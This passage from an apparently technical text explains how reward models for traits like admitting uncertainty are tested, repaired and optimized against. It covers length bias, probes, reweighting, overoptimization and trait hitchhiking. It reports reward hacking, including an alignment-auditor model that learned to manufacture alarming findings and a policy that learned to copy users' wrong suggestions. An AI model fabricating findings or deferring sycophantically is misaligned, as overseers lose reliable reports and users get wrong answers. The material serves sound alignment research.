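Reber and colleagues also applied double rewriting to public reward models and found much smaller effects of length than simple averages gave. They suggest that reported length bias may be mostly an artefact of the simple comparison. Yet one of the models they tested, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, got 86.5% of easy pairs and only 43.3% of hard pairs right in *RM-Bench*. The two results are compatible, because even a small bonus for length can reverse a ranking when the responses otherwise score about the same. In one *RM-Bench* example, a different reward model gave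 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a version with one crucial word wrong. When the wrong version had an extra clause, it scored 4.66. *RM-Bench* also varies Markdown, so its style differences are larger than differences in length alone.

### Changes that should make no difference

The developer can also change the wording while keeping the trait. Wu and colleagues applied 28 such changes to RewardBench. Some were mechanical, such as adding quotation marks or spaces around punctuation. Others imitated everyday noise, such as typos or repeated translation into Spanish and back. Most affected both responses in the same way, so even if a change made them harder to read, the reward model should still have scored the better one higher.

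All ten of the leading reward models tested lost accuracy. Swapping the answer formats in the maths pairs, so that the wrong solutions had the LaTeX box, could lower accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The models' ranking also changed. Among the seven models that give each response a score, the one that was best on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

Wu and colleagues also trained their own reward model in the standard way. The edits lowered its accuracy on ordinary chat pairs from 93.6% to 78.3%. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by only 5 points, so most of the loss came from less natural edits. On safety pairs, however, paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 11.8 points, more than the other edits did on average.

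Accuracy can stay the same when rankings change, because the changes can cancel out. If rewording turns 8 of every 100 rankings from right to wrong and another 8 from wrong to right, accuracy is the same even though 16 rankings have changed. A developer should therefore count changed rankings as well as measure accuracy.

For admitting uncertainty, the most informative edits are to the hedge itself. A reward model that has learned the trait should score a response about the same whether it says "I could be wrong about this" or "I'm not entirely sure". But a paraphrase can change the amount of doubt. Wu and colleagues screened some of their changes with an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, requiring a score of at least 0.7. *RMGAP* used a similar check with the same threshold for its paraphrased prompts. "I'm sure it's Luganville" and "I'm not sure it's Luganville" might well pass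 such a check, so someone has to confirm that both versions express the same doubt. This makes the test more work than it first appears.

Failing this test is more informative than passing it. Typos and quotation marks rarely change which response is longer, so a reward model that ranks by length would pass much of *reWordBench*. A failure under random typos shows only that the model is fragile, but a failure under a targeted change, such as the swapped answer formats, identifies the feature responsible.

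### Several traits and several tests

A reward model can pass all these tests and still measure something broader than its trait. Anthropic's trait preference model, for example, also did reasonably well on psychopathy, which was not one of its training traits. Psychologists have the same problem with personality questionnaires, and in 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check for it. Different measures of one trait should agree (convergent validity), and they should not agree too closely with measures of traits that are supposed to be distinct (discriminant validity). Campbell and Fiske recommended measuring several traits by several methods, since two measures may agree only because they use the same method, such as a questionnaire.

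The developer trains one reward model for each trait and tests each model on every trait's pairs. The percentages in this table are invented. The "statements" column is for a second method, in which the reward model scores "Yes" and "No" as answers to items such as "I would tell a user when I was guessing".

| Reward model trained for | Uncertainty, free-form pairs | Uncertainty, statements | Warmth pairs | Low desire for power pairs |
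|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting uncertainty | 88 | 79 | 52 | 70 |
| Warmth | 54 | 51 | 90 | 57 |
| Low desire for power | 68 | 64 | 55 | 91 |

The uncertainty model does well on its own trait by both methods, and it is close to chance on warmth, at 52%. The warmth model scores 90% on the same warmth pairs, so they aren't too noisy to rank. A figure well below 50% would be a problem, since selecting for uncertainty would then tend to select against warmth.

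The 70% accuracy on desire for power is ambiguous. The model may be responding to a modest tone common to both traits, or the responses with less desire for power may also admit more doubt, in which case even a perfect uncertainty model would score above 50%. To distinguish these explanations, the developer can have a judge select the desire-for-power pairs in which both responses express doubt equally well. A model that measures only uncertainty should score about 50% on those pairs.

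The most useful extra test sets cover traits that people might confuse with the target. For example, giving in to the user can look like humility. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models then preferred the answer that agreed with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. A reward model for warranted uncertainty should do better, because a user's mistake is not a good reason to abandon a correct answer.

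### Inspecting the reward model's internals

A developer with access to the reward model's internals can look for the trait there, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the response from the model's internal activations. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, used probes to compare public reward models on six properties, including harmlessness and verbosity. They kept each reward model fixed, trained a probe on its final internal state and tested it on about 1,000 responses. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the probe distinguished harmful from harmless responses 90.9% of the time and succinct from verbose ones 82.2% of the time.

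Probe accuracy also needs a baseline. Probes for five of the models in this comparison scored exactly 90.9% on response complexity. One would expect this match if about 91% of the test responses had the same label and the probes nearly always predicted it.

Even an accurate probe doesn't prove that the score uses the trait. The score is w·h, a weighted sum of the numbers in the final internal state h, with weights w. Suppose h contains only two numbers, one for doubt and one for length, and w is (0, 1). A probe can read doubt perfectly from the first number, but the score depends only on length. We should expect probes to find traits like doubt, because a reward model starts as a language model that can already distinguish hedged sentences from direct ones.

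To test whether the score depends on the trait, the developer can remove the trait direction and see if the score changes. If p is a direction of length 1, removing it turns h into h − (p·h)p and lowers the score by (p·h)(p·w). The change is zero when p and w are perpendicular, however well p predicts the trait.

Fein and colleagues found a direction for hedging by averaging the models' internal states for answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and subtracting the average for direct versions of the same answers. Removing this direction made all five of their reward models score hedged answers more favourably, so it had been lowering those answers' scores.

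A direction may encode more than the trait it is labeled with, though. In another experiment, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured the correlation between the level each reward model preferred and whether it chose the correct answer. Removing the directions for the three levels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. In the second model, the directions evidently encoded information about correctness as well as a preference for confident language.

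Warranted uncertainty is harder to find than hedging. Hedged wrong answers and direct right answers show it, while direct wrong answers and hedged right answers lack it. If all four types are equally common, each group is half hedged and half wrong. A reward model that represents hedging and correctness only as separate, additive quantities will have the same average state for both groups, so subtracting one average from the other won't reveal the trait. A probe that finds warranted uncertainty and works on new questions is evidence that the model represents the combination of hedging and correctness. A reward model that ranks all four types correctly must represent this combination in some form, because a fixed bonus for hedging can't both raise the scores of wrong answers and lower those of right ones.

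Probes find only the properties that the developer tests for. Sparse autoencoders can suggest others. These are separate neural networks that learn to describe a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it. Riggs used them on six layers of a 7-billion-parameter preference model, with about 32,000 features per layer.

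One feature in the reward model was active on "I don't know". Removing it raised a preferred response's score from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the rejected response's score unchanged. Other features responded to phrases like "You're right" and "I stand corrected", and adding such a phrase to a plain factual answer raised its score considerably. Using this model to select for humility might produce more concessions to the user and fewer admissions of ignorance.

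Removing the "I don't know" feature explained only part of the low scores for such answers, and missing punctuation seemed to explain some of the rest. Riggs also looked only at the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps, so the study may have missed features that matter in pairs with smaller gaps. One commenter asked whether the method was any better than reading high-scoring responses, guessing why they scored well and editing them to check. Riggs replied that the features also show what else an edit has changed by accident. That would be an advantage, but the study didn't compare the two approaches.

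The later layers are especially hard to inspect this way. Riggs's autoencoders worked worse there, and Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *SteerRM* that autoencoders made for the original language model described a reward model's activations poorly after layer 9. If the reward model combines doubt and correctness in those later layers, a sparse autoencoder could find a feature for "I'm not sure" and miss the part that determines whether the hedge is warranted.

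## Removing surface features from a reward model

If a reward model scores padded answers too highly, its developer can change the training pairs, the model's design, or the internals of the finished model. Any of these changes can remove part of the trait along with the surface feature, and total pairwise accuracy often doesn't show whether that has happened.

### Reweighting the training pairs

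In the earlier example, the response with more of the trait was also the longer one in 80% of pairs. The simplest fix is to give each of the other 20%, the conflict pairs, four times the weight. The longer response is then preferred in half the pairs by weight, and the length bonus that minimises the loss falls from 1.39 to 0.

With these weights, 100 balanced pairs give estimates about as precise as 64 equally weighted pairs would. Balancing also gives labelling errors more weight, because a wrong label on a pair where length and the trait agree makes it look like a conflict pair, and conflict pairs are weighted more heavily. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, 26 of every 100 pairs look like conflict pairs, and 8 of those 26 have the wrong label. Balancing then raises the wrong labels' share of the total weight from 10% to about 17%.

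The developer can also add pairs of responses that show the trait equally but differ in length, and label them as ties. Training on these pairs pushes the two scores in each pair closer together, which works against any length bonus. *Patterning in Practice* cites a proof by Moya and colleagues (2026) that, in a simplified model, such ties reduce reliance on surface features without harming what the model learns about the features it should reward. To use this method, the developer has to know which surface feature to vary.

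A method called patterning instead calculates a weight for every training pair from its estimated effect on a benchmark. *Patterning in Practice* applies it to a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B and trained on 74,508 of Skywork's preference pairs. The researchers sampled 400 slightly different copies of the trained model by adding noise to its parameters while keeping them close to the original. For each copy, they estimated the loss on the training pairs and on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard comparisons. If the copies that do better on a particular training pair also tend to do better on hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should lower the loss on hard comparisons. The formula is

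susceptibility = −Cov(benchmark loss, loss on the pair − average training loss),

where the covariance is across the copies. A negative value means that more weight on the pair should lower the benchmark loss.

The researchers then aimed for higher loss on easy comparisons and lower loss on normal and hard ones, because a model that relies on style gets some easy comparisons right through style. They solved for the smallest changes to the pairs' weights predicted to move the losses in those directions, and retrained Gemma on the reweighted pairs. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs they swapped the winner and loser. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours of computing time on Nvidia's B200 chips.

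### A repair in numbers

The table shows one run of each model, in percent. The average is the mean of the three RM-Bench figures.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 66.5 | 74.0 |
| Reweighted by patterning | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 65.7 | 72.5 |
| Reweighted by length only | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 61.7 | 64.6 |

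Patterning reduced the gap between easy and hard accuracy from 45.6 points to 19.7, while average accuracy fell by less than a point. Over five runs, hard accuracy rose by an average of 14.2 points, while overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points (standard error 0.4), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would therefore see no effect from the repair.

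The length-only version lowers a pair's weight in proportion to how much longer its winner is. It has the best hard accuracy of the three, but its easy accuracy is below 50%. Under the noise model used earlier for RM-Bench, the original model gives the more elaborate style a bonus about 1.4 times as large as the part of the score gap that reflects correctness. Patterning cuts the bonus to about 0.7 times that part. Length-only reweighting turns the bonus into a penalty of about 1.4 times, so the bias is as strong as before but favours plain answers.

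The researchers scaled the length-based weights to match the size of patterning's weights. This made many of them negative, which reversed the labels on many pairs in which the preferred response was longer. The experiment was therefore not a fair test of length-based weights in general, and the researchers acknowledge that a milder version might do better.

Whether a repair lowers total accuracy also depends on the test pairs. In public preference datasets, the longer response wins 56–63% of the time, according to figures cited in *Patterning in Practice*. On a test with 60% easy pairs and 40% hard ones, the original model would score 69.4% and the patterned one 66.1%. Even a perfect repair could lower accuracy on such a test, as in the earlier length example.

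With equal numbers of easy and hard pairs, removing only the style bonus should raise accuracy. The noise model predicts a rise from 64.8% to about 68%, but accuracy after patterning was 64.2%. Patterning removed only part of the bonus, and it probably also weakened the model's ability to judge correctness. The small fall in normal accuracy, where style can't help, is further evidence of that weakening.

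The averages also combine very different results across subjects. On chat questions, over five runs, easy accuracy fell from 90.5% to 65.5% and hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, so the advantage of elaborate style disappeared, while normal accuracy rose slightly. On code, hard accuracy stayed at about 29%. On harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The right response to these requests is a full answer rather than a refusal, so there is good reason for it to be longer.

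The researchers traced much of this collapse to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a refusal less than half as long. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27 and reversed the labels on 27% of them. Resetting their weights to 1 brought accuracy on easy comparisons for such requests back to 83.0% and kept the overall gain on hard comparisons. A developer can investigate a side effect like this one because each weight belongs to a pair that someone can read.

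A more detailed target, with separate goals for each subject, also avoided the collapse. It raised overall RM-Bench accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy by 4.3. RM-Bench is not a held-out test here, because its losses determined the weights. RewardBench 2 is more independent, although the researchers consulted it when choosing their targets.

### Separating the trait during training

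Patterning needs a benchmark that already varies the surface feature. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) proposes CausalRM, which doesn't require the developer to name the feature. CausalRM splits the reward model's final internal state into a "causal" part, meant to hold what raters care about, and a "non-causal" part for features such as length and style. Only the causal part affects the score.

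Training minimises a combined loss, with weights a to d that the developer chooses:

loss = preference loss + a × (information in the causal part) + b × (information in the non-causal part) + c × (reconstruction error) − d × (adversary's loss).

The preference loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The information terms penalize storing any information, so the causal part should drop whatever doesn't help predict the labels. The reconstruction error measures how badly a decoder rebuilds h from the two parts, which keeps the model from leaving them empty. The adversary is a small extra network that learns to predict the labels from the non-causal part, while the rest of the model learns to make that prediction fail.

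Yang and colleagues report that CausalRM is less sensitive to length and sycophancy than standard reward models on maths and dialogue tasks. But nothing in the loss identifies length as a surface feature. If the longer response is preferred in 80% of the training pairs, minimising the preference loss favours keeping length in the causal part. The adversary also pushes length out of the non-causal part, because training tends to remove whatever would help it predict the labels from there. The method should therefore work best on features that predict the labels weakly, such as leanings inherited from the base model. An earlier design, ODIN, explicitly separates length from quality by giving each its own output, but it covers only the feature the developer has named.

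### Editing a finished reward model

Developers can also repair a reward model without retraining it. Sun and colleagues' method, SteerRM, uses sparse autoencoders to find and switch off features that respond to formatting. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with Markdown and one without. They ranked the features by how strongly and consistently Markdown activated them, and kept the top ten. When the reward model scores a new response, SteerRM sets those ten features to zero, converts the result back into ordinary activations and passes them through the remaining layers to compute the score.

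Removing surface features from six reward models built on Llama raised their accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons by an average of 7.3 points, but lowered it by 5.1 points on easy comparisons and 1.0 on normal ones. Applying features found in one model to another was riskier. When features from a Skywork model were applied to a model called Tulu, Tulu lost much of its ability to judge correctness and its bias reversed. Its accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on hard comparisons, but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on easy ones and from 73.8% to 63.4% on normal ones.

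Sun and colleagues argue that sparse features are necessary because a simpler edit failed. They subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain activations from every response, and the Skywork model's easy accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8%. But this edit also changes plain responses, which have no Markdown to remove. Fein and colleagues instead removed only as much of a direction as each response contained. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the edits, 70.1% after removing the hedging direction and 69.3% after removing the length direction. Their formal test ruled out only an average loss of five points or more.

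With the hedging direction removed, all five reward models preferred the direct version of an answer on questions where they ranked the plain answers correctly, and the hedged version where they ranked them wrongly. A general penalty on hedging had apparently been hiding a nearly correct order for warranted uncertainty. That order depends on the reward model's knowledge, however, which may differ from the policy's. RewardBench 2 accuracy stayed at 70.1%, so it did not reflect an improvement that matters a great deal for this trait.

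Fein and colleagues also found that all five models favoured answers in certain positions in a list, and that removing a direction reduced this bias in three of them. Agreement with users was harder to fix, because edits that made the models less likely to accept a user's wrong suggestion also made them less likely to accept a right one, or had other drawbacks. In these models, the activations that carry the tendency to agree with users seem to carry useful information too.

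### When one bias replaces another

Removing a reward model's bias toward one surface feature, even completely, can make another bias worse when a developer trains a policy on the model's scores. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that this can happen when surface features are correlated with one another and each is partly informative about quality. The reward model then learns to reward several of them, and after one is removed, training can still push the policy toward the others.

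Suppose the reward gives 1 point per unit of length and 1 per unit of confidence. In the policy's responses, both features follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is −0.5 because hedges make answers longer and less confident. At the ideal end point of reinforcement learning with β = 1, confidence rises by its own coefficient plus the correlation times the coefficient for length, which is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the developer removes the length bonus, confidence rises by 1, even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed, because hedges no longer earn points for making answers longer.

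With a correlation of +0.5, confidence would rise by 1.5 before the repair and by 1 after it, so removing the length bonus would also reduce overconfidence. With no correlation, the repair would not affect confidence. The repair's effect therefore depends on how the features are correlated in the policy's own responses, which the reward model's test pairs may not show.

Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score computed only on fixed test data, including pairwise accuracy, can always distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias or lowers true quality. This holds even if the test data include the true reward of every response. Their proof keeps the reward model, the repair and the test data the same and changes only the starting policy. Accuracy therefore can't guarantee that a repair succeeded, but it can still be useful evidence. Their definition of a shifted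 bias is broad, since it counts any change in another surface feature, including a welcome fall in overconfidence.

One experiment tested the idea by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a strong Skywork reward model and subtracting a penalty for length from the reward. With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, and sycophancy showed no reliable change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

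The experiment doesn't prove that higher confidence caused the wrong answers, since shorter answers may leave less room to work out a fact. It also used only one policy and one reward model. But confidence rose, as expected from the example when hedges add length. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the penalty a success.

A correction can fail even on the feature it targets. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that estimates how scores rise with length across many prompts and subtracts the trend. Across five reward models, the average absolute correlation between score and length, pooled over all prompts, fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n selection compares responses to the same prompt, and within individual prompts, all four of the newer models now tended to score shorter responses higher, and three had a stronger length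 bias than before.

They also surveyed 30 published works on repairing such biases. Twelve reported better policy outputs but didn't track enough other features to rule out that the bias had shifted to another feature. None of the 30 reported enough evidence to confirm that a repair had fully succeeded.

### Reading accuracy before and after a repair

If a developer removes length bias from a reward model for warranted uncertainty and total accuracy falls from 84% to 80%, the model may have lost a shortcut that worked on the test pairs, or some of its ability to judge uncertainty. To tell which, the developer needs to compare accuracy on the same pairs before and after the removal, grouped by whether the right response is longer than the wrong one, shorter, or the same length. If accuracy becomes more similar between the longer and shorter groups and holds steady on pairs of equal length,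 the removal has probably worked. If accuracy is now higher when the right response is shorter, the removal has gone too far. A fall on pairs of equal length suggests that the model has lost some of its ability to judge uncertainty.

The developer should also check features that the repair did not target. For this trait, that means checking how the model scores hedging on wrong and right answers separately. If the repaired model scores a direct wrong answer above a hedged one of the same length more often than the original did, removing the length bias has made the model worse at the trait, even if total accuracy has risen.

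A repair can also change the size of the score gaps. Halving every gap leaves accuracy the same, but in reinforcement learning it has the same effect as doubling the strength of the drift penalty. A policy trained on the repaired scores might then show less length bias only because it has changed less overall. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the scale of the scores before and after a repair. They also recommend testing the repaired model with at least two starting policies and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting responses.

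## What selecting on the reward does to the trait

A reward model is useful only if selecting on its score changes what the policy writes. The resulting increase in the trait depends on the model's accuracy, how much the policy's responses vary, and how many responses the developer samples. The developer can calculate this increase by making a few assumptions about the scores.

### From accuracy to correlation

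Each response the policy might write to one prompt has a score R from the reward model and a true amount T of the trait. Suppose R and T are jointly normal across these responses, so that both follow bell curves and the average T at a given score rises linearly with that score. The correlation ρ between R and T is then enough to describe how well the score tracks the trait, from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one.

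The reward model ranks two randomly drawn responses correctly when the difference in R has the same sign as the difference in T. These differences also have correlation ρ, and the chance that their signs match is

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π.

When both differences are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, we can treat them as the projections of one arrow onto two axes in a plane. The arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, and the angle between the axes is arccos(ρ). The differences have opposite signs when the arrow points into either of two opposite wedges, each as wide as that angle. Together the wedges cover arccos(ρ)/π of the circle, so the accuracy is 1 − arccos(ρ)/π.

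A developer who knows the accuracy can turn the formula round to get the correlation:

ρ = sin[π × (accuracy − 1/2)].

In the earlier example on easy and hard pairs, the reward model got 92% of contrastive pairs right, with a trait gap of 2 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the policy's ordinary responses to a prompt vary in the trait with a standard deviation of 0.5. The scores then have a variance of 1.25, with 0.25 from the trait and 1 from the noise, so ρ = 0.5 / √1.25 = 0.447. The earlier formula for ordinary pairs gives an accuracy of about 65%.

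### What best-of-16 delivers

The highest of n scores from a bell curve lies some distance above the average, and statisticians have long had tables of that distance. In standard deviations it averages 1.029 for 4 scores, 1.766 for 16 and 2.508 for 100. Each standard deviation of score brings ρ standard deviations of the trait, so

gain in the trait = ρ × (average distance of the highest score).

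For the reward model in the example, best-of-16 selection raises the trait by 0.447 × 1.766 = 0.79 standard deviations. One standard deviation is 0.5 units, so the gain is about 0.39 units, a fifth of the 2-unit gap between the two sides of a contrastive pair. Despite the model's 92% pairwise accuracy, the selected responses show the trait less strongly, on average, than the winners in the contrastive pairs.

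Most of the shortfall comes from the policy. Best-of-16 sampling would gain only 0.88 units even with a perfect reward model, because the policy rarely produces responses with much more of the trait than usual. The developer would need that perfect model and about 20,000 samples per prompt to gain the full 2 units.

The table gives the gain for other accuracies, in standard deviations of the trait among the policy's own responses.

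| Accuracy on ordinary pairs | ρ | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 65% | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 1.14 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.73 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 85% | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.57 | 2.23 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.74 | 2.48 |

Raising pairwise accuracy from 55% to 65% nearly triples the gain in the trait, but raising it from 85% to 95% increases the gain by only about a tenth. Going from 4 samples to 16 takes four times as much compute and increases the gain by about 70% at any accuracy.

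These figures assume that the developer measured accuracy on pairs from the same policy and the same kinds of prompt, with labels that reflect the trait. If a fifth of the labels are wrong at random, a measured accuracy of 65% means a true accuracy of 75%, and the gain from best-of-16 is 1.25 instead of 0.80. The figures also assume a bell curve, but admitting uncertainty may be closer to something a response either does or doesn't do. A policy that already admits uncertainty in 90% of the places where it should has little room to improve.

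Selection also changes every other property that correlates with the score. Suppose the correlation between length and score is 0.6. The same best-of-16 selection then raises length by 0.6 × 1.766 = 1.06 standard deviations, more than it raises the trait. If the standard deviation of the policy's answer length is 50 words, the selected answers are on average 53 words longer. Selection lowers properties that correlate negatively with the score, so if warmth has a correlation of −0.2, it drops by 0.35 standard deviations.

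The 65% accuracy is compatible with any of these side effects or with none of them. Sampling more or fewer responses doesn't change how much length increases relative to the trait, because both grow in proportion to the increase in reward. In this example, length rises 1.34 standard deviations for each standard deviation the trait rises, whether the developer takes the best of 4 responses or the best of 100. That ratio would change only if the correlations changed, for example through a successful repair of the reward model.

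### Goodhart's law and the highest scores

In the example, the response that best-of-16 selects scores on average 1.97 units above the policy's mean, but its trait level is only 0.39 units higher. The other 1.58 units are noise, because a response can reach the top of sixteen by getting a lucky score as well as by having more of the trait. A developer who looked only at the scores would wrongly conclude that selection had delivered almost the whole contrastive gap, since the winner's score in a contrastive pair leads by 2 units on average.

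This effect has the name regressional Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. It is the same regression to the mean that makes the top scorers in one exam do less well, on average, in the next. When the score is the trait plus independent normal noise, the expected gain in the trait is

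gain in trait = gain in score × (trait variance) / (trait variance + noise variance).

The fraction is 0.25 / 1.25 here, so a fifth of any rise in score is a rise in the trait. Regressional Goodhart makes selection raise the trait less than the score, but under these assumptions more samples always bring more of the trait.

In practice the trait can fall, because the highest scores may have a different cause from ordinary scores. Suppose one response in 100 contains a phrase that the reward model scores above everything else, and that these responses have an average amount of the trait. About 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such response, and the reward model gets half of those pairs right instead of 65%. This lowers its overall accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, too little to notice in a test with a few thousand pairs.

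The phrase comes up much more often under selection. It appears in 15% of sets of 16 samples, 63% of sets of 100, and almost all sets of 1,000. Whenever a set contains the phrase, a response with the phrase is selected and the trait gains nothing. The average gain is therefore 0.44 standard deviations with 4 samples, 0.67 with 16, 0.41 with 100 and practically zero with 1,000. If responses with the phrase have less of the trait than average, heavy selection produces less of the trait than no selection.

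Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a curve of this shape in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human, used it to label comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then selected and trained responses with the small models and scored the results with the gold one. The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. For best-of-n selection they fitted

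gold score gain = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants for a given reward model, and d measures how far selection has moved the responses away from the policy's usual ones. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.35 for best-of-16.) The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Independent normal noise alone would have slowed the rise without reversing it, so the small models must also have been wrong in a more systematic way about the responses they scored highest. A gold reward model is a convenient stand-in for a person, and its own blind spots count as truth in such an experiment.

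More capable systems exploit rewards too. An alignment auditor is a language model that questions another model to find bad behaviour. Rosu and Wang (2026) first trained one with rewards that scored each investigation separately (*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*). The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same target and rewarded the better one, but they also had to mix in harmless targets to keep false alarms rare.

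### The Price equation

The best-of-16 calculation assumed normal distributions and linear relationships. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive a more general result for language models that needs neither assumption. They point out that it is an equation George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution under natural selection.

Let s be the amount of some trait in a response, and let ω be the response's new probability, after selection or a training step, divided by its old one. A response with ω = 2 has become twice as likely. The new average of the trait is the old average of ω × s, because multiplying each old probability by ω gives the new one. The old average of ω itself is 1, since the new probabilities have to sum to one. The change in the average is therefore

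change in trait = average of (ω × s) − (average of ω) × (average of s),

which is the definition of the covariance between ω and s. The trait rises if the responses that became more likely tend to be the ones with more of it.

Suppose a policy hedges in 20% of its answers to questions beyond its knowledge, and a training step raises this to 26%. Each hedged answer has become 1.3 times as likely, so ω is 1.3 for hedged answers. If s is 1 for a hedged answer and 0 for a direct one, the average of ω × s is 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.26, and subtracting the original average of s, 0.20, leaves a covariance of 0.06. The equation is an identity that holds for any way of changing the probabilities, as long as no response with zero probability gains a positive one.

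Best-of-n selection is one way to change the probabilities of a policy's responses. If a share u of the responses score lower than a given response, selection multiplies that response's probability by n × u^(n−1). With 16 samples, a response at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, and one at the median practically disappears. Putting these weights and the bell curves into the Price equation gives the same gain of 0.79 standard deviations as before.

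The ideal end point of reinforcement learning, where each response's probability grows by a factor proportional to e^(score/β), is another. For jointly normal scores and traits, the covariance works out as

gain in trait = Cov(score, trait) / β.

In the example, the covariance of score and trait is 0.25. With β at 1, the trait rises by 0.25 units, less than with best-of-16. With β at 0.1, it would rise by 2.5 units, or five standard deviations. Hardly any of the policy's original responses have that much of the trait, so the prediction holds only if the straight line continues far beyond what the developer has tested.

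The change in the average trait value includes a second term, the average of ω × (change in s), when the same text can produce a different value after training. Biologists call this term transmission. It can matter if the trait is the strength of some internal activation, since training can change how strongly the same text activates it. The term is zero for traits in the text, such as whether an answer hedges, because they don't depend on which version of the policy wrote the text.

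### Trait hitchhiking

Training a language model on a reward can raise or lower a trait that the reward doesn't explicitly target, because the trait goes with outputs that training makes more or less likely. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. The same thing happened to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred for tameness alone from 1959. Within a few generations they also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

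The researchers first built a small artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. Every response had a hidden quality, and its chance of earning a reward depended only on that quality. Some responses also had a trait, and the researchers could set how strongly the trait correlated with quality. They trained the policy for 2,000 steps with GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and makes the ones with above-average reward more likely.

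The trait rose when it was positively correlated with quality and fell when it was negatively correlated, even though it had no effect on the reward. Adding up the Price equation's covariances reproduced the trait's path exactly, which was guaranteed because the researchers could calculate every probability. The more useful result is that the calculation needs few samples when the exact probabilities are unavailable. With 64 or more sampled responses per step, the estimated total change by the end of training was within about half a percentage point of the true change, but with fewer it could be off by 2.4 points.

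The second experiment used a real language model with half a billion parameters, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. It answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6, and each prompt included an answer suggested by the user. Soubki and colleagues rewarded only correct answers and varied how often the suggestion was right during training, from 10% to 90% of the time. To measure sycophancy, they gave the model 512 test questions twice, with a different wrong suggestion each time, and calculated how much more often it chose an option when the prompt suggested it. A model that ignores suggestions scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

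When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when training had no suggestions, its sycophancy ended near zero. Averaged over three runs, the sum of the estimated covariances differed from the directly measured change by less than 0.033 in every condition.

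Copying the suggestion earned this model reward, whereas the foxes' ears didn't make them any tamer. The prompt asked for a single letter and responses were limited to 16 tokens, so the model had little room to work anything out. A guess is right 25% of the time, so copying a suggestion that is right half the time works better. The reward had no term for following suggestions, so the case fits the researchers' definition, but the model was also learning a shortcut that works. If suggestions were right 90% of the time, a policy that always copied them would get 90% of the training questions right, and a developer who watched only the reward might think the model had learned arithmetic.

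In the third experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school maths problems and used a sparse autoencoder to measure 15 internal features as traits. Before training, five features were associated with correct answers, five with wrong answers, and five with neither. The researchers trained only the layers after the one they measured, so the same text always gave the same feature values and the transmission term was zero.

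Over 20 training steps, the features that had correlated with correct answers generally strengthened, those that had correlated with wrong answers generally weakened, and the neutral ones mostly changed little. The step-by-step changes calculated with the Price equation had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes. But the features levelled off after about three to five steps, while the model's accuracy on the maths problems kept improving. A correlation that a developer measures before training can therefore indicate which way a trait will move, but not how far. Nobody has said what the 15 features represent, so the experiment supports the method of tracking them but doesn't identify any worrying trait.

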